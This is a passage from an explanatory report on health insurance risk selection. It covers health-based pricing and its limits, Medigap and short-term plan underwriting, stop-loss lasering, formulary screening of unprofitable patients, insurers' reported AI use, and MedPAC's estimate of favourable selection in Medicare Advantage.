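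The five-to-one ratio depends heavily on how much the basic plan covers. When it covered only 40 percent of costs, everyone still ended up in it under community rating, and they were $4,472 a year worse off than with the 60 percent plan. In that case adverse selection caused most of the loss. Pricing by four health groups moved more than half of people into the generous plan but left people with steady incomes another $2,192 a year worse off. A regulator who bans health-based pricing therefore has good reason to set a decent minimum level of cover as well.

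Risk adjustment also helps. With the formula the federal government proposed for the ACA, 49 percent of people chose the generous plan under community rating. This was worth $349 a year to them, more than half of the $619. The result assumes that the regulator can see everyone's health perfectly and that insurers do not exaggerate how sick their customers are.

The study's biggest limitation is that its main simulation required everyone to buy insurance. In a market where healthy people can go uninsured, community rating could do more harm than these figures suggest. The data also came from employees of a single large firm, who may differ in health and income from people who buy their own insurance.

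### Why insurers refuse some people outright

The four largest insurers in the American market for individual health insurance rejected one in seven applications between 2007 and 2009, even though an insurer that can charge each person their predicted cost has no obvious reason to refuse anyone. Hendren (2013) argues in *Private Information and Insurance Rejections* that people with serious conditions often know things about their own risk that an insurer cannot find out. For instance, someone who has had a stroke knows whether their children will look after them and whether they are willing to do the exercises that might keep them out of a nursing home.

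Suppose an insurer knows only that an applicant has had a stroke, and that the chance of such a person entering a nursing home could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, with every value equally common. Any policy that appeals to someone with a 60 percent chance will also appeal to everyone with a higher chance. Together these people have an average chance of 80 percent, so the insurer has to charge at least 80 cents for each dollar it would pay out. The person with a 60 percent chance may find that too expensive and drop out, which raises the average again. Hendren proves that no insurer can profitably sell any policy to the group if the following holds for every chance of loss *p* below 100 percent:

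*p ÷ (1 − p) × (value of an extra dollar after the loss ÷ value of an extra dollar without it) ≤ P ÷ (1 − P)*

Here *P* is the average chance of loss among people whose own chance is *p* or higher. The left side is what a person would pay for a little insurance, and the right side is the cost of providing it to that person and everyone riskier. In the stroke example, trade could take place only if an extra dollar were worth more than twice as much after a loss as without one.

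To test this, Hendren used a survey that asks older Americans how likely they think they are to enter a nursing home, become unable to work or die within a certain period. He compared their answers with what later happened, and used insurers' underwriting guidelines to identify who would have been refused cover. Among those people, the answers helped predict the outcome even after he accounted for what insurers could observe. He found no clear sign of such private knowledge among people insurers would have accepted. He estimates that for a market to exist, the people insurers refuse would have to accept a markup equivalent to a tax of 82 percent on long-term care insurance, 66 percent on disability insurance and 42 percent on life insurance.

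Hendren's explanation is that healthy people are much alike, while sick people differ in ways that are hard for insurers to see. He suggests that this also explains why health insurers refuse some applicants, but he did not test it in that market. If he is right, better prediction could lead insurers to accept some people they now refuse, as long as the predictions reflect what applicants already know about their own risk. Medical records may show how severe a stroke was, but they are unlikely to show whether the patient's daughter plans to move in to provide care.

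### When the insurer knows more than the customer

Large datasets can also give the insurer the advantage. *Inverse selection* (Brunnermeier, Lamba and Segura-Rodriguez, 2026) models an insurer that understands a customer's risk better than the customer does. The customer knows their own habits, such as whether they eat badly, but their costs also depend on a physical weakness that nobody can observe directly. The insurer has studied thousands of other people and knows how often bad habits and the weakness go together.

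Suppose people with bad habits expect to be expensive, but the insurer knows from its data that they rarely have the weakness and cost less than others. The insurer can profit by selling them a lot of cover at a price that reflects their fears. If customers believe whatever they are told, the insurer profits most by misleading everyone in this way. People who are unlikely to fall ill then buy too much insurance at a high price, and people who are likely to fall ill buy too little. The insurer also profits on average from customers who ignore what it tells them and keep their own assumptions, though for some findings it earns less than it would if they knew the truth.

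Sophisticated customers are harder to exploit because they can infer what the insurer knows from the policies it offers. Brunnermeier and colleagues show that the insurer should therefore offer the same full-cover policy across a range of findings, chosen so that people with good and bad habits cost the same on average. Knowing their own habits then doesn't help customers who see this policy predict their costs, and the insurer can charge as much as the cover is worth to them. Outside that range, the insurer reveals what it knows and uses full and partial cover to separate customers, much as in Rothschild and Stiglitz's model.

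Competition from insurers without the data makes customers better off and raises total welfare. A rule forcing the insurer with the data to publish its statistical findings also helps customers, but it reduces that insurer's profit by more than customers gain.

Brunnermeier and colleagues offer no data on how common any of this is. Their main model assumes a single insurer that commits in advance to what it will reveal, and they report from continuing work that the insurer gains much less without that commitment if customers reason perfectly. But they suggest a way to look for the problem. If customers fail to draw the right conclusions from the policies on offer, the people with the most generous cover should be the least likely to claim, whereas under adverse selection they should be the most likely.

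### The case for charging by risk

Charging people according to their risk keeps the healthy insured without forcing or subsidising them. It also removes an insurer's reason to avoid sick people, since a customer who costs $31,000 and pays $31,000 is no less profitable than one who costs and pays $1,000. And if staying healthy lowers the premium, people have a financial reason to do it.

The first two advantages depend on the tenth person being able to pay $31,000, which someone with an ordinary income cannot do. Risk-based prices may therefore keep the other nine in the pool only by losing the person who most needs insurance. A government could pay the difference, and the nine would then contribute through their taxes instead of their premiums.

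The argument about prevention is harder to judge, because Handel and colleagues did not include prevention in their simulation. Their figures suggest that, to make up for a loss of $3,082 a year, prevention would have to bring benefits worth about half of average medical spending, or about a quarter if people could save and borrow freely. Those benefits include better health as well as lower bills. That seems a lot to expect from premiums, because people cannot change their age or the genes they inherited, and they already have strong reasons to avoid a heart attack. Pricing by diagnosis can also discourage people from seeing a doctor, since someone who suspects they have diabetes can keep their premium down by not getting tested. A narrower rule, such as the ACA's surcharge for tobacco users, can reward a particular healthy choice without charging people more for being ill.

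Long-term contracts might protect people from reclassification risk while still letting insurers price by health. Under one type, the insurer guarantees to renew the policy and not to raise the premium if the customer falls ill. The economist John Cochrane proposed another type in 1995, which keeps one-year policies but pays anyone whose health gets worse a lump sum large enough to cover their higher future premiums.

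Either way, people have to pay early. Suppose each of the ten has a one-in-ten chance of an illness that adds $30,000 a year to their costs for five years. Protecting them against it costs $15,000 each, ignoring interest, on top of the ordinary premium. Few young people have that much to spare. If the insurer spreads the charge over later years, a rival can offer a cheaper policy to everyone who has stayed healthy, and the insurer has to cover the sick without the healthy members' contributions. Better prediction helps the rival pick out the healthy more accurately.

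Cochrane's scheme works in theory if both sides can bind themselves to pay, perhaps by setting money aside in advance. An employer's plan offers some of the same protection while a worker stays in the job. Crocker and Moran (2003), cited by Handel and colleagues, found that employers provide more insurance in occupations where people tend to stay longer. But in a 2015 review, Handel and colleagues found almost no empirical work on how much long-term contracts help.

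## Where do insurers still price or refuse by predicted health?

The ACA's community rating applies to the ordinary insurance that individuals and small employers buy. Insurers can still use predicted health when they sell short-term plans and policies that supplement traditional Medicare, for which they assess each applicant. They can also use it when they sell "level-funded" plans to small employers and stop-loss insurance, which protects employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves. For these two products, the insurer assesses the whole workforce and sends the quote to the employer.

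### Short-term plans

Insurers designed short-term plans for people with a temporary gap in coverage, such as those between jobs, and most last one to six months. Federal law does not treat them as ordinary individual insurance, so insurers can refuse applicants and vary premiums by health, sex and age without limit. *Examining Short-Term Limited-Duration Health Plans* (Long, Lee and Cervantes, 2025) reviewed about 200 plans from nine large insurers in the 36 states where such plans are on sale. These insurers would probably turn down anyone who was pregnant or had cancer, diabetes, depression, heart disease or obesity. All the plans excluded conditions the buyer already had. According to KFF's *Examining Short-Term Limited-Duration Health Plans in 2026* (2026), published in December, insurers can still turn people down for their health and exclude existing conditions.

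In the ten cities that Long and colleagues compared, the cheapest short-term plan cost a 40-year-old woman 6 to 19 percent more than a man of the same age. In Phoenix, a 60-year-old man paid about four times as much for the cheapest short-term plan as a 40-year-old man did. The cheapest plan in the Marketplace's Bronze tier, which has low premiums and high deductibles, cost the 60-year-old about twice as much as the 40-year-old.

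Many of the cheapest short-term plans cost at most two-thirds as much as an unsubsidised Bronze plan, partly because they keep out sick people and partly because they cover less. Nearly half of the short-term products did not cover outpatient prescription drugs, and almost none covered maternity care. A subsidy can make Bronze cover cheaper than a short-term plan. In Houston, a 40-year-old earning $45,140 would have paid less for subsidised Bronze cover than for the cheapest short-term plan, by 5 percent for a man and 23 percent for a woman. Healthy people who get no subsidy therefore have the most to gain from a short-term plan.

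Buyers of short-term plans face reclassification risk within months, because anyone who falls ill has to apply again when the plan ends. Insurers also do some underwriting after the sale. If doctors find a cancer during the term, the insurer can refuse to pay for treatment on the grounds that an "ordinarily prudent person" would have seen a doctor about earlier symptoms. Losing a short-term plan does not entitle anyone to join a Marketplace plan mid-year, so the patient may have to wait for the next enrolment period.

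Nobody has a current count of the people in these plans. A congressional investigation made the most comprehensive estimate, that about 3 million people had one at some point in 2019. The number may have grown since August 2025, when the Trump administration announced that it would not prioritise enforcing the previous administration's limits on the plans. UnitedHealthcare then began selling a version that lasts longer than federal rules permit, according to KFF's *As ACA Deadline Approaches, Some Price-Sensitive Consumers May Consider Switching to Short-Term Plans*. In 14 states, members of the Farm Bureau, a farmers' organisation, can also buy health plans that are not legally insurance, if they are healthy enough to pass underwriting.

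### Medicare supplement policies

Patients on traditional Medicare pay part of their bills themselves, and many buy a private policy, known as Medigap, to cover some of that share. People aged 65 or over can buy any Medigap policy, whatever their health, within six months of first joining the part of Medicare that covers doctors' services. After that, insurers in most states can refuse them or charge them more because of their health, as KFF's *Medigap Guaranteed Issue Requirements* explains.

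KFF Health News' *In Switching to Original Medicare, Beware of Medigap Plan Refusals* lists the main exceptions to Medigap underwriting. Connecticut, Massachusetts and New York let people buy a policy at any time of year, and Maine lets them buy a basic one during one month each year. People who choose a Medicare Advantage plan when they first qualify at 65 can switch to Original Medicare and buy Medigap within a year. Members whose plan leaves their area can also buy a Medigap policy without underwriting until 63 days after their coverage ends. That protection matters more than usual in 2026, when withdrawals were expected to force about one in ten Medicare Advantage members out of their plans.

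Other members can return to traditional Medicare, but they have to pass underwriting to buy a Medigap policy unless another federal or state exception applies. KFF's *Nearly Three-Quarters of Medicare Advantage Enrollees Could be Denied a Medigap Policy* estimates that 20.9 million members, or 74 percent, had a condition in 2023 that could lead to a refusal. Not all of them would be refused, since the list includes asthma and high blood pressure, and insurers' rules differ. But a member who develops cancer and finds the plan's network too narrow may only be able to return to traditional Medicare without a Medigap policy to fill its gaps in coverage.

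In comments to state insurance regulators, Schiffbauer Law Office (2026) says that about 20 states have given people more chances to buy a policy without underwriting, and warns that such rules can cause "rate shock" for existing policyholders. The concern is reasonable because people who can buy at any time have a reason to wait until they are ill. A state can reduce the problem by letting only existing policyholders switch.

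### From prescriptions to a quote

Medigap applicants who face underwriting usually fill in a health questionnaire. Nick Ortner, an actuary at the consulting firm Milliman, told KFF Health News that insurers increasingly ask for permission to check applicants' prescriptions too. He said insurers often base their decision mainly on prescription history, rather than on a physical examination or medical records. Milliman sells such checks, so Ortner knows the business but also has a financial interest in it.

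A data vendor matches the applicant's name and date of birth to claims held by the companies that manage drug benefits. It returns a list of drugs, doses and dates, and software infers the applicant's illnesses from the list, such as diabetes from insulin. The software then applies the insurer's rules or calculates a risk score. It can infer the wrong illness, because doctors prescribe many drugs for more than one purpose. Metformin, for example, is mainly a diabetes drug, but doctors also prescribe it for polycystic ovary syndrome.

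For a small employer, the process starts with a list of workers and any family members who will join the plan. The vendor looks for each person's prescription and medical claims, scores the people it finds, and typically scores the rest on age and sex alone. Suppose it finds eight of a firm's ten workers, with an average score of 0.6, and gives the other two a score of 1.0. The firm's average is 0.68. If the average person costs $8,000, the insurer expects claims of $5,440 per worker. If one of the eight scored 8.0 instead of 0.6, the firm's average would rise to 1.42 and expected claims to $11,360 per worker.

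Averaging predictions across a group cancels out some of the individual errors, but if the errors are independent, the typical error in the average for ten people is still about a third as large as the error for one person. An insurer that sells to thousands of firms can absorb these errors, but a single firm may pay far too much or too little.

### Level-funded plans and stop-loss insurance

An employer with a level-funded plan pays the insurer a fixed amount each month. The payment covers part of the claims the insurer expects, a fee for running the plan, and stop-loss insurance against higher claims. Legally, the employer pays its workers' medical bills itself, so the ACA's pricing rules for small firms do not apply. In practice, the stop-loss insurer bears most of the risk.

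KFF's *2026 Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2026) found that 38 percent of covered workers at firms with 10 to 199 workers were in such plans. The survey's totals imply about 6 million workers, not counting their families. The number who have left the community-rated market is smaller, because in most states the ACA's small-employer rules stop at 50 workers, and insurers could already take health into account when pricing larger firms. KFF also warns that some employers may not know which kind of plan they have.

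Larger employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves often buy stop-loss insurance separately. It can cover any one worker's costs above a set amount, the whole plan's costs above a set total, or both. At firms with 200 or more workers, three-quarters of workers in self-funded plans, or about 35 million people, are in plans with stop-loss insurance.

A stop-loss insurer can also single out one worker, a practice known as lasering. Suppose a firm with 200 workers has a policy that pays any worker's costs above $100,000, and one of them has haemophilia and needs $500,000 of drugs a year. At renewal, the insurer might raise the threshold to $500,000 for that worker alone. The employer would then have to pay another $400,000, or $2,000 for every worker in the firm. Federal law forbids the health plan from charging the worker more or offering worse benefits because of the illness,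 so the worker may never hear of the change. But the employer now knows that one person accounts for much of its health costs.

### When healthy firms leave the pool

Level-funded plans can draw healthy firms out of the regulated market. Suppose the ten people in the pool work for two firms, with five healthy workers at the first and the other five, including the person who costs $31,000, at the second. An insurer that can predict the workers' costs would offer the first firm a price close to $1,000 per worker, instead of the community rate of $4,000. If that firm leaves, the premium for the second rises to $7,000 per worker.

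Risk adjustment can't fix this, because it moves money only between insurers in the regulated market. The first firm can also return to that market if one of its workers becomes seriously ill and its level-funded price jumps, because insurers there must accept it at the community rate. It can therefore pay a low price while its workers are healthy and share the cost with other firms when they get sick.

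The best-known estimate of the damage comes from a 2012 simulation by Matthew Buettgens and Linda Blumberg of the Urban Institute, published before the ACA's rules took effect. They found that premiums for single workers in the regulated small-employer market could be up to 25 percent higher if small firms could buy stop-loss insurance that left them with no more risk than an ordinary policy. The 25 percent figure is a forecast and the top of their range, so it doesn't show how much level-funded plans have raised premiums since. KFF says only that the plans could meaningfully affect competition.

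The loss to the regulated market also depends on what firms with healthy workers would do without level-funded plans. Some might offer no insurance if they had to pay the community rate. In that case, level-funded plans cover their workers without taking anyone out of the regulated market's pool.

### Consumer data and AI

Insurers can also try to predict health from non-medical information. In 2018, the news organisation ProPublica reported that data brokers were supplying the health insurance industry with details such as people's education, net worth, marital status and online purchases. One broker, LexisNexis, said it used 442 non-medical attributes to predict a person's medical costs. Insurers told ProPublica that they used such data to find patients who needed help, not to set prices.

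Some evidence has since come from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents the state officials who regulate insurance. Sixteen states surveyed 93 health insurers, with answers due in January 2025. NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* reports that 84 percent were using AI, defined broadly enough to include some standard statistical models. In each of the main markets, only three or four insurers were using or considering AI to build social factors into prices, and those that gave details were still at the research stage. About 4 percent were using or exploring AI to detect smokers, whom the ACA lets insurers charge more.

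In the individual market, 38 insurers said they were using, planning or exploring AI to calculate some part of their prices. The most common purpose was forecasting how much care people would use and what it would cost. None reported having such AI in production, either in this market or in insurance for small and large employers. But elsewhere in the survey, 22 insurers said they already had AI in production for "product pricing and plan design". Plan design may explain much of the difference, since eight insurers had working AI that helped design plans or services for particular groups in the individual market. Many insurers also skipped the question about progress. Of the 17 that named cost forecasting, only three said how far they had got.

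The survey's biggest limitation is that it covered only ordinary medical insurance and student plans. It left out short-term, Medigap and stop-loss policies, so it provides little evidence about AI in the markets where insurers have the most freedom to price by health. A few answers still provide some. One insurer said AI predicted the costs and diseases of employer groups, and that it could use the results to recommend products to them. Another listed underwriting software from Gradient AI, describing it as a way to improve "risk assessment, pricing, and profitability". That sounds like the vendor's marketing, and the insurer gave no error rate to support it.

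Consumer data probably improves predictions less than medical history does, just as neighbourhood data added little predictive power beyond diagnoses in Irvin and colleagues' model. But consumer data could be more useful to an insurer that has no medical records for an applicant.

### Private insurance in Germany

Germany allows health-based pricing in private insurance, which about one in ten Germans has instead of public insurance. The privately insured are mostly civil servants, self-employed people and employees with high incomes. Private insurers ask applicants about their health and can refuse them, exclude a condition or add a surcharge.

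The insurer can use a customer's health in this way only when the policy starts. It cannot later cancel the policy or raise the customer's premium because they fall ill, though it can raise premiums for everyone with the same policy. It also charges young customers more than they cost and saves the difference for their old age. This is a real example of the long-term contracts that economists have proposed to protect against reclassification risk.

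The protection makes it hard to switch insurers. A new company will assess the customer's health again, and only part of the savings can move with them. Someone who has become ill may therefore have to stay, even if the service is poor. The public system also loses some of its healthiest high earners, who would have paid in more than they cost.

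## When prices cannot depend on health, how do plans select patients?

An insurer that has to accept everyone at the same price can still influence who applies. For example, a plan with high charges for insulin will attract few people with diabetes. Risk adjustment makes such tactics pointless only when the payment for each member matches what the insurer expects that member to cost.

### What a patient is worth to a plan

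A plan's expected profit on a member is a simple subtraction:

*expected profit = risk-adjusted payment − cost the plan expects*

Suppose Ruth and Frank are both 72 and have diabetes and heart failure. Both have a risk score of 1.5, so with a base rate of $12,000, Medicare pays their plan $18,000 a year for each. Ruth's heart failure is mild and she collects her prescriptions on time, so the plan expects her to cost $13,000. Frank has been hospitalized twice for heart failure and has trouble washing and dressing, so the plan expects him to cost $23,000. It expects to make $5,000 on Ruth and lose $5,000 on Frank.

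The formula pays the right total for the two of them, $36,000 for $36,000 of care. If the plan had only the information used in the formula, it would expect each of them to cost $18,000 and would have no reason to prefer Ruth. It has an incentive to prefer her because it can predict their costs more accurately than the formula does. A very sick patient can also be profitable. If the payment is $65,000 for someone who costs $60,000, the plan makes $5,000.

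Plans may be able to predict patients' costs better than the regulator can. Medicare's current formula explains at most about 19 percent of the variation in spending. *How does risk selection respond to risk adjustment?* (Brown, Duggan and colleagues, 2012) cites research suggesting that plans can predict at least 20 to 25 percent.

Rose, Bergquist and Layton (2017), in *Computational health economics for identification of unprofitable health care enrollees*, took the part of an insurer looking for the members who lose it money. In the ACA's markets, a plan receives premiums plus or minus a risk adjustment transfer. If all plans charge the average cost, the loss on a person comes to:

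*loss = actual cost − average cost × (person's risk score ÷ average risk score)*

They calculated this for about two million privately insured adults, chosen to resemble Marketplace customers, and used machine learning to predict it from 239 facts about each person's prescriptions. The R-squared was only 0.046, which suggests that risk adjustment worked fairly well, though prescriptions would predict nothing if it worked perfectly. Ten of the facts gave about three-quarters of the accuracy.

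The plan cannot refuse Frank, so it needs some feature that will discourage him from joining. *Incorporating self-reported health measures in risk equalization through constrained regression* describes two conditions for this, which the economists Ellis and McGuire worked out. Patients must be able to foresee needing a service, and people who use it must also tend to use other services that the plan covers. Insulin meets both conditions, but treatment for a broken leg fails the first because hardly anyone choosing a plan expects to break a leg.

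### Drug lists

Insurers publish lists of the drugs they cover, called formularies, and sort the drugs into tiers with different charges. Someone with multiple sclerosis can look up the drug they take before choosing a plan.

Geruso, Layton and Prinz (2017), in *Screening in Contract Design*, tested whether Marketplace insurers use these lists to deter unprofitable patients. They first used insurance claims to estimate how much the users of each of 220 drug classes would cost a Marketplace plan and how much revenue they would bring in. For most classes the two figures were close. People who took one type of drug for angina cost about $24,000 a year, far more than their premiums, but brought in about $25,000 after risk adjustment and a temporary scheme that shared the cost of very large claims. For a few classes the figures were far apart. People who took drugs in the class that includes Copaxone,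 a treatment for multiple sclerosis, cost $61,000 and brought in $47,000, so a plan lost $14,000 on each of them.

Geruso and colleagues then compared the formularies of 501 Marketplace plans in 2015, which had 10.2 million members, with those of about 3,200 employer plans. Large employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves don't have the same reason to deter sick people. If Marketplace plans restricted a drug only because it was poor value, employer plans should have restricted it too.

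The Marketplace plans were more likely to restrict the drugs that unprofitable patients took. In the 5 percent of drug classes where insurers had most to gain from deterring patients, restrictions were about 30 percentage points more likely (a 70 percent increase), after adjusting for how each plan treated other drugs and how employer plans treated the same drugs. The restrictions included refusing to cover a drug, requiring approval before each patient could have it, and putting it on the "specialty" tier. Patients usually pay a percentage of a specialty drug's price, which for an expensive drug can exceed $1,000 a month until they reach the yearly limit on out-of-pocket costs. A drug on the tier below costs them about $100 a month.

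Plans also restricted cheap drugs, including generics, if the people who took them were unprofitable. An insurer trying only to save money on drugs would have little reason to do that, so this is some of the strongest evidence that selection played a part. Pfizer, which benefits when insurers cover drugs generously, helped fund the research but had no right to review it. The results describe the market in 2015, and CMS has since added some prescriptions to the ACA's formula, so the losses on particular drugs may now be different.

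HIV drugs provide a simpler example. Jacobs and Sommers (2015) examined 48 Marketplace plans and found that 12 of them put every drug in a common class of HIV medicines on tiers with high charges. Members of those plans would have paid more than three times as much per drug as members of the others. A plan may charge more for one drug in a class to steer patients towards a cheaper equivalent, but that doesn't explain high charges for every drug in the class.

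Carey (2017) found similar behaviour in Medicare Part D, in which private plans cover prescription drugs. The payment formula relied on old spending data, so it set payments too low for conditions with expensive new drugs and too high for conditions with new, cheap generics. Insurers offered better coverage of drugs for the conditions that had become profitable. This is a good test because drug companies and patent law largely determine when new drugs and generics arrive, so insurers did not choose which conditions became profitable.

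### Hospitals and advertising

Plans can also attract or deter people through the hospitals they cover, a method Van Kleef and colleagues mention along with waiting times and requirements for prior approval. Shepard (2022) studied hospital coverage in Massachusetts, which had a regulated insurance market before the ACA. Plans that covered the state's most prestigious hospitals attracted people loyal to those hospitals. These customers were expensive even after risk adjustment, partly because they used high-priced hospitals for care they could have had elsewhere. When a large plan dropped the leading hospital group in 2012, many of that group's patients switched to plans that still covered it.

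Two equally ill patients can therefore differ in profitability because one prefers expensive hospitals. A formula based on diagnoses cannot account for this preference. Shepard's model also suggests that stopping plans from dropping these hospitals would not necessarily leave people better off overall, because covering them encourages patients to use expensive care.

Advertising works earlier, by influencing which people consider a plan. Aizawa and Kim (2018) found that Medicare Advantage insurers aimed both mass advertising and direct mail at people likely to be profitable. The advertising attracted healthy people who had just become eligible for Medicare. It also lowered premiums, because plans with healthier members could charge less. Sicker members of the same plans may have benefited from the lower premiums, even though selection raises costs for the taxpayer.

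### When Medicare's formula improved

If plans gain from information that the payment formula leaves out, a natural remedy is to add more information to the formula. Medicare did this in 2004, when it started basing payments on some seventy groups of diseases. Brown and colleagues examined the results by comparing people who switched to private plans with people who stayed in traditional Medicare, using survey data and official records for Medicare beneficiaries from 1994 to 2006.

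As intended, people who joined private plans after 2004 had higher risk scores, relative to those who stayed in traditional Medicare, than people who had joined earlier. But their costs were lower relative to their scores, by enough that Medicare overpaid by more for each new member than it had under the earlier, cruder formula.

This can happen because costs vary much more among sick people than among healthy people. A plan that receives $3,000 for a healthy member can make at most $3,000, which happens if that person never sees a doctor. A plan that receives $25,000 for someone with heart failure can make $10,000 if it finds a patient whose heart failure is mild. Before the change, Hispanic beneficiaries cost about $1,200 less than Medicare paid plans for them. After it, those with a history of heart failure cost about $3,500 less than the new, higher payment.

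Brown and colleagues estimated the overpayment at $15 billion or more in 2006, over 4 percent of Medicare's spending. They found no sign that members or insurers had gained enough to offset the increase.

Other evidence is more favorable to the new formula. In 2012, Joseph Newhouse and colleagues concluded that better risk adjustment, together with limits on when members could change plans, had largely succeeded in reducing selection. Brown and colleagues list earlier studies in which people who switched to private plans had cost 20 to 37 percent less than similar people who stayed. MedPAC, which takes diagnoses into account, finds a gap of 4 to 13 percent for people who switched between 2008 and 2023. These studies used different methods, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that adjusting for diagnoses removed a good deal of selection. It is less clear whether this saved money, because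 a smaller percentage error on a much larger payment can be a larger sum.

### MedPAC's $57 billion estimate

MedPAC projects that favourable selection will raise Medicare Advantage payments in 2026 about 11 percent, or $57 billion, above what the same people would cost in traditional Medicare. Coding intensity adds another $22 billion. Without these two effects, private plans would cost Medicare about $3 billion less than the traditional programme, so the projected net extra payment is $76 billion.

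Nobody can observe what members of private plans would have cost in traditional Medicare. MedPAC therefore starts with members who spent at least two full years there before they switched, and calculates a "selection percentage" for each of them in the last year before the switch:

*selection percentage = actual spending ÷ (county's average spending × risk score)*

In a county where a person with a score of 1.0 costs $12,000, someone with a score of 0.8 is predicted to cost $9,600. If that person actually cost $8,400, their selection percentage is 87.5.

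People's spending tends to move back towards the average after an unusually cheap year, so MedPAC would exaggerate selection if it applied the same percentage to later years. It therefore estimates how the percentage changes over time from people who stayed in traditional Medicare. For example, for a member who joined a plan in 2018 with a percentage of 92, the comparison group is people who stayed and had a percentage between 90 and 100 in 2017. They must also have the same Medicaid status as the member and, if they died, have died at about the same time, since people near death cost more than their scores predict. MedPAC adds the group's average change to the member's starting percentage.

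In 2023, private plan members as a whole would have cost 91 percent as much in traditional Medicare as the payment system predicted, so the prediction was about 10 percent higher than their cost would have been. The figure stayed between 90 and 91 percent every year from 2015 to 2023, even as private plans grew to cover far more of the population. Selection was favourable among members with high risk scores as well as those with low scores, which fits the finding that sick patients can be profitable. The exception is people with kidney failure, for whom MedPAC found roughly no favourable selection.

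The weakest step is applying the result to members without enough history for the full calculation. Only about 8 million members, roughly a quarter of the total, had enough. Another 35 percent joined a private plan as soon as they qualified for Medicare, so they had no costs in the traditional programme to examine. MedPAC assumes that each of them resembles the members it could study who joined in the same year and had the same Medicaid status and a similar life expectancy.

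That assumption may be cautious. MedPAC cites a study by Teigland and colleagues (2025) in which about 11,000 people who joined a private plan at 65 had previously cost about 13 percent less, after adjusting for risk, than people who chose traditional Medicare. For people who had Medicaid before they qualified for Medicare, MedPAC calculates a gap of 23 percent from figures by Pelech and colleagues (2025). When MedPAC added race, spending and other characteristics to its matching, one at a time, the 2023 result changed by less than one percentage point.

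### The insurers' reply

Insurers' associations have paid for research that disputes the estimate. *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* (2026), by Lieberman and Ginsburg in Health Affairs Forefront, describes the main objections and defends MedPAC. Neither author is neutral, since Ginsburg is a former MedPAC vice chair and one industry report also criticizes a study they co-wrote.

In that report, FTI Consulting objected that MedPAC infers the costs of private plan members from traditional Medicare without using data on the care they receive from their plans. MedPAC and most academic researchers avoid the plans' own records because those records are incomplete. FTI also criticised MedPAC for leaving out people with kidney failure and for not adequately accounting for Medicaid status. MedPAC has since addressed both of these points, and its estimate of selection hardly changed.

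A study by the data company Inovalon found that private plans attract people who cost more than expected, the opposite of MedPAC's conclusion. It followed 10,287 people who joined a plan within three months of turning 65 and stayed for two years, and compared them with 35,243 similar people in traditional Medicare. Its advantage is that it uses data from before people joined Medicare. But it leaves out everyone who joined later, qualified through disability or had been uninsured, so it provides little evidence about most of the 35 million people in private plans. It also excludes anyone who left within two years, and MedPAC notes that people who leave private plans tend to cost more than their scores predict. Another Inovalon study found even more favourable selection among people who joined at 65 than MedPAC had.

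Insurers also argue that MedPAC ignores the value of private plans' benefits, such as dental care and limits on out-of-pocket costs. That is a fair point about whether the programme is worth its price, but it does not affect MedPAC's estimate of how much more Medicare spends.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget estimates for Congress, reached a similar total in 2026. *CBO Analysis Suggests $1 Trillion in Medicare Advantage Overpayments* (2026), by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, reports that CBO projects Medicare will spend 5 to 10 percent more on the average private plan member than on the average person in traditional Medicare. But CBO estimates that spending on a given person would rise by about 15 percent if they switched to a private plan. The second figure is higher because private plan members tend to be healthier or use less care, so they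 should cost less than average to begin with. CBO based its estimate on a review of existing research, so it is only partly independent of the studies that support MedPAC's estimate. The argument continued into the autumn, when MedPAC's chair, Amol Navathe, defended its analysis at an insurers' event (Pifer Parduhn, *MedPAC chair defends Medicare Advantage overpayment analysis at insurer lobby event*, 2026).

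### Plans' actions and patients' choices

The $57 billion includes favourable selection whatever its cause, so it does not measure how much insurers gain by deliberately avoiding sick people. MedPAC says that the available data often make it impossible to separate the causes. For example, someone who dislikes going to the doctor may accept a limited network in return for free dental care, while someone with a rare cancer may stay in traditional Medicare to keep a particular specialist. Both decisions lower private plans' costs relative to the payments they receive, even if no insurer encouraged either one.

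Medigap may add to the effect, because people tend to use more care when it pays part of their bills. If people with Medigap make up a growing share of those left in traditional Medicare, average spending there will rise, and payments to private plans will rise with it.

Audits with fictitious customers can isolate what insurers do, because the customers have no preferences of their own. Bauhoff (2012) sent enquiries from invented applicants in different parts of Germany to the country's public insurance funds, which compete for members and must accept everyone who applies. The funds were less likely to reply to applicants from regions with high medical costs, such as western Germany, or to follow up with them. The German formula did not adjust for region at the time, so the funds could expect to lose money on these people. The study shows that some insurers select deliberately even under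 strict rules, but its results cannot be used to estimate how much money is at stake in other countries.

With drug lists, it is harder to tell whether a plan is deterring sick patients by choice or because competition forces it to. Suppose one plan covers multiple sclerosis drugs generously while its rivals do not. Patients with the disease will move to it, and it will lose thousands of dollars on each. The plan may have to cut the coverage to survive, even if its managers would like to keep it. Geruso and colleagues describe this pattern as a market failure that no single insurer can correct.

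The choice of remedy depends on the cause of selection. Lower payments would reduce the cost to taxpayers whatever the cause. Rules about marketing and plan design can change only what insurers do, and insurers can often work around them. The ACA requires Marketplace plans to cover at least one drug in every class, but when Geruso and colleagues studied these plans, the law did not specify which tier the drug had to be on. Medicare gives special protection to certain classes, including HIV drugs, but Rose and colleagues warn that protecting a short list would leave insurers with many other classes that help to identify unprofitable patients.

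### Would a perfect formula end selection?

Better prediction by the regulator helps. If Medicare knew about Frank's hospital stays and trouble dressing, it could pay the plan more for him and less for Ruth, and the plan would have less reason to prefer her. The results for most drug classes in the Marketplaces show that a formula can remove much of the incentive to select patients. But some selection would probably remain even if the formula's predictions were perfect.

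*Cherry-picking profitable patients* (2023), published by Medical Xpress, describes a mathematical model by Zhaowei She, Turgay Ayer and Daniel Montanera. They argue that Medicare Advantage plans would select patients even if the regulator had perfect information, because a plan can use money it receives for one group of patients to subsidise another. Suppose Medicare pays a plan $10,000 for each member of two groups, which is what each member would cost in traditional Medicare. The plan can treat people in the first group for $8,000 by managing their illness well, but cannot save anything on the second. It therefore has a reason to cut services that the second group values and spend the money on extra benefits that attract the first.

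She and colleagues propose changing the rule on medical loss ratios. A plan's medical loss ratio is roughly the share of its revenue that it spends on care, and Medicare requires private plans to keep it at 85 percent or more. A plan can meet that requirement overall while spending much less than it receives on some patients and much more on others. The proposed rule would account for these subsidies between groups. The proposal comes from a theoretical model, so its effect on real plans is uncertain. A rule based on spending could also weaken a plan's incentive to provide care cheaply.

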